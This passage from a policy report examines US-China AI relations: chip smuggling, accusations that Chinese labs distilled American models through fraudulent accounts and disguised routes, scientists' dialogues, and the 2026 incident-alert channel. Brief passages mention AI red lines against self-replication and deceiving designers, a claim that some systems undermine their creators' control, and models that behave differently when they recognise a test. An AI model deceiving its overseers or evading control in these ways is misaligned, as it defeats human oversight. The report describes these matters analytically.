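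Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials are investigating on suspicion of sending chips to China. Three weeks after BIS announced its October 2023 restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign offices, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singaporean company. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner, although it had no customers. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence, because it was not formally a Chinese company. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* sets out this history, drawing on reporting in The New York Times. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

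Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and in June 2025 put the company on a "no-sell" list. That did not stop Nvidia's other customers from supplying Megaspeed. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Nvidia could sell to Aivres without a licence because US rules do not forbid selling AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States.

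In his written statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. This claim is narrower than the earlier denials because it depends on what Nvidia believed and covers only its own customers. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips.

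The hearing did not establish how many chips had gone to China, which McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, considered the most important thing to find out. He called Huang's answers about the quantities sent to Megaspeed "evasive and noncommittal". Without that number, nobody can say how much difference the official licences make. Approving 100,000 H200s would matter less if smugglers had already delivered several times as many better chips.

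Senators were also concerned about chips that never enter China. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, complained that Chinese developers were renting advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such rentals were separate from smuggling and largely legal until the November rule. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed both the administration and Nvidia for the sales to China. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

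McGuire expects Congress to pass further controls by the end of the year. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. American negotiators could not then offer those chips in a trade deal, even if the president wanted to.

### Copying a model through its answers

A laboratory short of chips can save some computing power through distillation, which means training its own model, the student, on the answers of a competitor's model, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the replies and trains the student to produce similar text. If the replies include worked reasoning, the student also learns how the teacher approaches a problem. The teacher's developer may have spent months of computing time on trial and error to get those answers, and the student's developer does not have to repeat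 that search.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models in January 2025. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its large R1 model. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a hard American mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on the examples.

Developers routinely distil their own models without objection, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build rival systems, and neither sells its services in China. American export controls on chips do not cover a model's answers, so a Chinese company that distils an American model may break a contract without breaking an export rule.

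OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but published little of it. In February 2026 it told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to do so, using disguised routes to get around its blocks. Anthropic gave much more detail that month, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

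Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, help from other companies. It reported that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company would be taking a risk if it invented such specific claims. But Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to trust that it correctly identified the people behind the accounts.

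The numbers are also weak evidence of how much the Chinese models gained. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made fewer than 1% of the exchanges, and its total was less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to train its own small models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have made a real difference, but measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only MiniMax could do.

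DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in a Nature paper in September 2025. It said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning. This is plausible because such text is common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later charges. Critics of the American laboratories say those companies trained on other people's writing without asking, which weakens their moral complaint even if it does not excuse fake accounts.

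The laboratories have mostly responded by restricting access. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and asks some business customers for identity documents. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were based. (BIS applied a similar ownership test to the Entity List later that month.) American laboratories also began to share information with one another about distillation attempts. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised the government would help companies defend themselves. Chinese officials called the accusation groundless.

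Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that Chinese laboratories owe some of their progress to copying models through distillation, so their success does not prove that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Both points are reasonable, though Anthropic has an interest in making these arguments because it competes with the laboratories it accuses. The dispute also makes it harder to imagine American and Chinese laboratories sharing information on threats, since one side suspects the other of theft and is seen as hostile in return.

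### Executives as go-betweens

Huang had better access to both governments in 2025 than most diplomats. He flew to Beijing days after the H20 restriction in April. In July he met Trump in Washington and, a week later, the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, in Beijing. On the flight home from the Busan summit, Trump told reporters that China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips, with the US government acting as a sort of referee. Huang then lobbied for months for the H200, and AsiaOne lists both the lobbying and the summit among the events that led to the new policy. In May 2026 he joined Elon Musk of Tesla, Tim Cook of Apple and other executives in Trump's delegation to Beijing. During Huang's brief absence from Nvidia in November, Trump telephoned him twice, as Mollman and Feldman report, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his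 return.

Chinese leaders cultivate such people as well. Xi received about 40 foreign executives in Beijing in March 2025, during the tariff fight. Meetings like this let Beijing make its case to people the American president will listen to, without asking Washington for anything.

Executives can raise subjects that officials have ruled out. The American delegation at the 2024 Geneva AI talks could not discuss relaxing chip controls, while Huang could argue for it publicly in either capital. But he was arguing for his own company's sales, and there is no public record of him carrying a confidential proposal from one government to the other. His access achieved more in Washington, where it helped to produce licences, than in Beijing, where officials kept limiting imports after he had won the licences. He could explain what his customers wanted, but he could not commit either government to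 anything.

American companies also disagree with one another about China. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic builds some of the models whose dangers an AI dialogue would cover, but it has no business in China and has accused three Chinese laboratories of fraud. The executives whom both governments welcome mostly sell chips, phones and cars. They are well placed to discuss trade but have much less to offer on how to test a dangerous model or what to do when one escapes control.

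## Scientists, think tanks and international meetings

American and Chinese scientists and former officials began discussing dangerous AI models and military accidents years before their governments did. They continued through 2025, when no official AI talks took place. The fullest public record comes from two series of unofficial dialogues, one among computer scientists and the other mostly among security specialists.

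### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The others were Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories of the resulting statement, four of them working in China. The statement asked governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

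They also wanted "red lines": if an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy. The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and named five. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
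- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Some of these lines are much easier to test than others. An engineer can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it copies itself. But nobody has defined an "undue" increase in power, and a model that had crossed the fifth line would look safe in tests. The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. They also wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on whether its AI regulations passed an international audit, which would be a form of linkage between trade and AI.

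Thirteen of the 24 people who signed in Beijing worked in China, including the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and a head of research at ByteDance. Six months later in Venice, the group made the clearest public appeal to separate AI safety from states' competition over AI capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to "carve out AI safety" as an area of scientific cooperation. It also recommends that national authorities report serious incidents, plan together for emergencies and fund research on ways to verify another country's claims about its AI.

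One possible way to verify a safety agreement was to build monitoring mechanisms into AI chips. Less than a year later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, partly over American proposals to track exported chips. A mechanism that verifies a safety agreement could also help BIS enforce its export controls, so the two uses would be difficult to separate even if both governments wanted to.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive people. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a researcher from Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory StepFun among the signatories. About six weeks after the meeting, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies.

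At a fifth meeting in London in April 2026, the scientists warned that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute that Zhang founded, published the full statement, which gives the United States and China "a particular responsibility" for coordination. In 2024 the group had said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks alone. In London it asked for identity checks on users, delayed releases and early access for people who defend computer networks, measures that would make sense if such systems already existed.

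The evidence that the meetings influenced governments comes mainly from participants. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a press release, reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. In a later release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies, but he did not name a policy.

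People are easier to trace than ideas. Yao and two other signatories, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from the American research group MIRI. Beijing evidently trusts these scientists, but they might have given it the same advice even if they had never met Bengio.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

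The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began their talks on AI and national security in October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set them up, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that he had feared an arms race in which neither government understood what the other was doing. The two teams had met 14 times by February 2026, usually in third countries and with funding from private foundations.

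Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, came to lead the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels and a director at a think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security among the Chinese members. It also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

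The Tsinghua and Brookings teams spent much of their time defining terms. By February 2023 Tsinghua had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and they had produced joint interpretations of 25. A promise about "autonomous weapons" means little if the two sides define the words differently. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described such weapons as ones that nobody can stop once they are launched, that kill indiscriminately and that learn beyond what their makers expect. Few generals would want a weapon that fits this description, so China could agree to ban "autonomous weapons" and still build most of the drones that worry the Pentagon.

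Later rounds moved on to the risk of losing control of AI systems, which the Americans had struggled to get the Chinese to discuss in the official talks in Geneva. In February 2025 an Anthropic director chaired a session on how to rank AI risks by severity, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). The round of February 2026 also covered terrorists' use of AI and its effects on nuclear and biological security (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

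DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series of unofficial talks in which participants imagined that a faulty algorithm had caused a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". They quickly saw that Blue-Land would never believe it was an accident unless Green-Land could show how it had tested the weapon. The American participants said this persuaded the Chinese to move from general principles to standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Some sessions went less well. A Chinese official once suggested, possibly as a joke, that a weapon that was 75% safe would be good enough.

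### From the unofficial talks to the leaders' statements

If think tank talks influenced any official text, it was most likely the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima in November 2024. That April, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* had reported that the US and Chinese teams agreed that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl later said the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle.

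The documents show that the experts agreed before the presidents did, but not that the presidents got the idea from them. The Pentagon had adopted a stronger version of the principle in 2022, and Sullivan's negotiations with Beijing had begun well before April 2024. The dialogue probably showed American officials that well-connected Chinese experts would accept the principle in talks with Americans, and gave Chinese officials time to get used to it.

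An anonymous participant in the talks in Thailand told DefenseScoop that without unofficial dialogues, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the Woodside summit in 2023. Such dialogues could plausibly influence officials, since the American participants met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to brief them afterwards. But the participant has a stake in the claim, and AI had become a leading political subject by 2023 anyway.

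The dialogues have proved durable. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in February 2025 and again in mid-November, two weeks after the Busan truce. The tariff fight took place between those meetings, and the nine-month gap was about 50% longer than their average, so the dispute may have slowed the talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has taken part since the beginning, said in 2025 that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and limited.

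Other unofficial talks have combined AI with semiconductors or trade. In October 2025, a group convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations discussed AI and semiconductors, and its *Consensus Agreement* (2025) made recommendations to both governments. An August 2026 meeting in Beijing, attended by Chinese government agencies, covered AI and trade (MLex, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*, 2026).

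### What the experts proposed in 2026

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official AI talks, experts in both countries published advice. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who runs the think tank's China centre, called the 2024 Geneva session "shambolic" and said the two sides must agree on an agenda before they meet. He suggested starting with AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) said the matter was urgent because American models had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would soon be able to do the same.

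Most of the American proposals were modest. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a Brookings discussion that October. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would start by discussing incidents using public information and gradually add more. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie wanted engineers to compare ways of testing for loss of control, including tests for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model because the two sides lack the necessary data and see the risks too differently. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic. MacCarthy and Schonander also preferred technical exchange to arms control.

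The Chinese proposals overlapped with these but were broader. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian recommends better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber operations. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the Lima principle to other nuclear powers and later, perhaps, to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes that the two sides break a nuclear decision into steps, identify the risk at each one and look for red lines both could accept. He also wants them to discuss jobs, climate and public health.

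Xiao criticises Washington for treating export controls and other AI policies as part of a contest with China, but neither she nor Sun makes relaxing the chip controls a condition for talks. Some Chinese commentators were less accommodating. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), said that China's real concerns were access to technology and easier export controls, and that Washington would not compromise on either.

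Several former American officials tried to win over sceptics at home by arguing that AI talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may work in Congress, but it also gives officials in Beijing who read it a reason to say less in the talks.

### Visas, lists and permission to speak

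Rivalry also limits who can take part in this work. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that it believes support military-civil fusion. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in sensitive fields. Two weeks later Trump announced that Chinese students could keep coming as part of the London trade deal on rare earths. Holding meetings in Munich or Dubai avoids at least the American visa restrictions.

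American scientists also face research security rules. A 2022 law bars members of certain foreign talent programmes from federally funded research, and universities must report money from abroad. Anyone who depends on federal grants has good reason to avoid a Chinese partner, even where the rules allow one.

The Entity List includes more than a dozen Chinese universities, most of them with military ties. An American may need a licence to share unpublished technical material with a listed institution, possibly including the details of a safety test. A listing does not restrict published research or forbid conversation. One member of the Tsinghua team in 2024 was a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which BIS had listed in 2020.

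Entity List restrictions may already have affected who takes part in IDAIS. Three people from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the head of Zhipu signed its statement on red lines in 2024. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 and the academy in March, and nobody from either organisation signed the Shanghai statement that July. This may be a coincidence, since the signatories change from one meeting to the next. Still, Zhipu builds some of China's most advanced models, so a safety dialogue needs people like its engineers.

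The Chinese government also restricts its own experts. Academics at state universities generally need permission to travel abroad, and broad laws on state secrets make it risky to discuss a laboratory's weaknesses with foreigners. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. An American therefore cannot easily tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or the official one. This makes the talks less useful as frank discussion but more useful for learning what Beijing will tolerate. Chan argues that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top".

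### The science agreement that left out AI

In December 2024 the two governments preserved an older channel, the US-China Science and Technology Agreement, by removing AI from it. Deng Xiaoping and President Jimmy Carter had signed the agreement in January 1979, and later governments renewed it about every five years. It provides no money but sets the terms on which agencies work together, including who owns the results. In one example of this cooperation, a large study of Chinese mothers in the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects.

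The US-China Science and Technology Agreement was due to expire in August 2023. That June, ten Republicans in Congress urged the State Department not to renew it, arguing that China used research conducted under it for military purposes. They cited a 2018 joint project that launched weather balloons. An American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon a few months before their appeal. The Biden administration extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024 while negotiations continued.

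On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a new version, valid for five years from the date the old one expired in August. The State Department said it covered only basic research and would not help develop "critical and emerging technologies", a term American officials use for fields such as AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. The new text added rules on sharing data, protecting researchers' safety, settling disputes and ending the agreement early.

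The signing came eleven days after the chip controls of 2 December and ten days after China's mineral ban. Scientific cooperation survived this serious technology dispute largely because American negotiators had removed the contested fields from the agreement. This let them answer critics who said that cooperation was helping China's armed forces, while weather and earthquake researchers kept their agreement. But AI was one of the fields removed, so this approach cannot help talks on AI risk. An American agency that wanted to compare safety tests with a Chinese one would have to find another legal basis.

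### Bletchley and the two UN resolutions

The United States and China first signed a common text on advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Raimondo and a Chinese vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, appeared on the same stage, two weeks after BIS had closed the A800 loophole. China was not part of the smaller group that met on the summit's second day to discuss government testing of new models.

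The two countries then backed each other's resolutions in the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the United States put forward the Assembly's first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July China introduced one on helping developing countries build and use AI, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

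Neither resolution is binding, both exclude military uses, and they avoid most of what the two countries disagree about, so the support, though real, required little of either country. China's text does appeal for a non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing could cite against the chip controls, but Washington could sign on because the text did not mention them.

| Date | Text or meeting | United States | China |
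|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI for developing countries | Co-sponsored | Proposed |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| September 2025 | Launch of the UN dialogue on AI governance | Rejected global governance | Supported it |
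| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founder and host |

This changed under the Trump administration. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not (Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*).

### The dispute over the UN and China's new organisation

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that only the United States pushed back, while China sided with developing countries that wanted a say. The UN still appointed a 40-member scientific panel, which the United States voted against, and held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance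 in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

Both positions suit the governments that hold them. The United States has the leading AI companies, and common rules could slow them down. China can expect many votes from developing countries in the General Assembly, where it can also portray American export controls as unfair to everyone. Each side also has better arguments. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the two countries, so other countries face risks from systems they had no part in building. R. David Edelman of MIT, who has worked on technology policy in government, replies that national governments already struggle to keep up with AI and that international organisations may be slower still.

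Beijing also set up its own organisation. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation body in Shanghai but gave few details, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *Special Edition*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. At least seven more signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University (2026). The Shanghai conference where China launched the organisation also produced two action plans, one on AI development and one on ethics (Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026)).

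The new organisation fits awkwardly with Beijing's view that the UN should lead. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system and reflects China's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. The Chinese foreign ministry responds in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The members could help China spread its technology and standards, but they can do much less about extreme risks because the companies that build the most powerful models are in the United States, which has not joined.

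Chinese officials present the UN and talks with Washington as compatible. When a reporter asked in late September 2026 whether a US-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Trump administration rejects the UN as the main channel but has agreed to direct talks, so these are the only setting both governments accept for discussing AI risk with each other.

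## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since his own in 2017. The summit in Beijing opened on 14 May, exactly two years after the Geneva session on AI, and he and Xi agreed there that their governments would resume talks on the subject. Responsibility for AI went to the people negotiating over tariffs and rare earths, rather than to the diplomats and security officials who had handled it in 2024.

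### What each government announced in May

Bessent gave the first public account of the talks in a CNBC interview during the summit. He said the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that keeping the US lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk.

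The official American account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published on 17 May, covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. Two days later, in reply to a reporter's question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

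Officials of both governments mentioned AI in May 2026, but only Beijing announced an agreement to hold talks. After the Woodside summit in 2023, the White House had explained the purpose of the talks, while the Chinese statement was short and vague. The omission in 2026 probably does not mean that Washington disagreed, since the White House had written a list of sales and market openings. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, similarly finds that Washington advertised deals throughout the summit while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

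Bessent and Guo described the subject differently, however. Bessent talked about keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, a goal that implies no wrongdoing by either government. Guo talked about developing and governing AI for the benefit of humanity. Neither description covered AI systems escaping human control, one of the extreme risks American officials had wanted to discuss in 2024.

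### Why Beijing was more interested than in 2024

Several specialists trace the change to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group of users that spring because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but later began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

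Paul Triolo, another of the specialists, went further, suggesting that Washington should at least consider letting China use such models for defence, since a large country with unprotected networks is a problem for everyone connected to it. The administration was moving in the opposite direction. By July it had pressed Anthropic to switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

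The Mythos explanation is plausible because Mythos would have given Beijing a concrete reason to talk, which it lacked in 2024, when Chinese officials dismissed American worries as academic. But this is outsiders' interpretation of Chinese motives. Beijing also wanted a calm year with two state visits, and agreeing to talk about AI required it to give up very little.

Bessent said Beijing had agreed to talk because America was ahead. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued instead that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing. Opinion in the United States did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to a dialogue but needed to see the details, while others thought it could backfire.

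### The Board of Trade and the Board of Investment

The White House described two other new bodies as the "cornerstone" of the May agreement. The Board of Trade manages trade in "non-sensitive goods", and its first task was to identify $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs. The Board of Investment lets the two governments discuss matters such as American companies' access to the Chinese market. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that Bessent was to chair this board for the United States.

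The Board of Trade's "non-sensitive" scope excludes the main dispute. Liu points out that it leaves advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room", along with Taiwan and military technology. The Board of Investment is less tightly defined, and Liu warns that Beijing could use it to seek looser American restrictions in return for purchases.

With the AI talks added, the two governments had forums for ordinary goods, investment and AI risk, but they had announced none for export controls. The information exchange that Raimondo set up in 2023 had been a regular place to raise complaints about those controls. In 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng took over handling such complaints, and they were also responsible for the trade truce. Neither government had committed in May to extending the truce, so the autumn talks had to cover both the truce and AI.

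### New York, 20 and 21 September

In July Reuters reported that the AI talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, with Bessent leading the US side. Triolo did not expect much from a first meeting. He thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable systems.

Bessent gave mixed signals before the meeting. About ten days beforehand, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later, he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The statements are compatible, since a government can race and still want to avoid accidents, but he aimed them at different audiences.

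The delegations met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters, which the bank lent because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close off much of the area. Bessent and Greer represented the United States, and He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang represented China. Their staff continued the talks on Monday. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the main American proposal was for each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty. He told reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

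Beijing did not respond publicly. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The Chinese readout listed AI alongside trade and investment but did not mention alerts. But by the end of that week, both governments had announced an incident channel. Either the preparations were further along than Li had indicated, or the commitment was loose enough for Beijing to accept quickly.

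Bessent described the weekend as a success "on trade and AI" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). Besides the formal AI dialogue, the officials discussed how to get the Board of Trade working. Greer said afterwards that the board "has been made operational", but gave no tariff rates or product lists.

### The request to the laboratories

Before the meeting, Nikkei reported that the Americans also meant to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Stanciuc relays that they also intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. Neither government's September statement mentions laboratories, so the proposal may have failed, or the two sides may have left it for later.

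Such sharing could help laboratories detect attackers who switch between American and Chinese models. For example, a criminal group might use an American model to write code for attacking hospital computers, then move to a Chinese model when the American laboratory closes the group's accounts. If the American laboratory shared the group's methods, the Chinese laboratory could recognise them within days. Companies already exchange this kind of information about ordinary malware.

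But the same information would help someone copying a model. To describe how it caught the criminals, the American laboratory would have to explain how it recognises false accounts and suspicious patterns of questions. Anthropic used evidence of that sort to accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and it would hardly want to tell them its detection methods. A workable version would probably have to go through the governments, or cover only the criminals' tools and targets, not how the laboratory found them.

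### How separate the AI talks were from trade

The New York talks appear to have met the first test of separation, that AI risk have its own agenda. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks. There is also no public sign that either side offered a step on AI in return for one on tariffs or minerals.

The pass needs qualification because Greer's statement described the American position, and no Chinese official endorsed it. The exclusion also left many trade issues open for discussion, including China's rare earth controls, which Beijing had suspended under the truce. Before the summit, the Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the AI agenda. That would have included the dispute over distillation, which is as much a commercial grievance as a safety problem. Neither government's September account mentions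 it.

Greer's exclusion of chips, if strictly followed, would help protect the AI talks and would also favor Washington, because chips are the part of the AI dispute that Beijing most wants to reopen. The American delegation in Geneva had insisted on the same rule, but the Chinese delegates still spent much of that day complaining about chips.

The arrangement failed the second test, that of separate officials and institutions. Bessent and He led the talks on AI, tariffs and the truce in the same building on the same weekend. MOFCOM made this official on 24 September, when its spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva session was earlier, but it came under the foreign ministry.

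Bessent and He could each get a decision from their president, which the heads of the Geneva delegations could not easily do. Both also needed the meetings to continue because neither wanted the truce to lapse. But choosing them made the AI talks depend on two people and on the state of a trade negotiation. It also gave Beijing an argument for discussing chips, since in China's view, if AI is part of the trade talks, so are the American restrictions on it.

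The foreign ministry's list of results from Xi's visit, by contrast, puts the trade mechanism and the boards under its fifth point and the AI dialogue under its seventh, without connecting them. Beijing had therefore published, within three days, two descriptions of where the dialogue belonged, and it could later use whichever suited it.

### The September readouts compared

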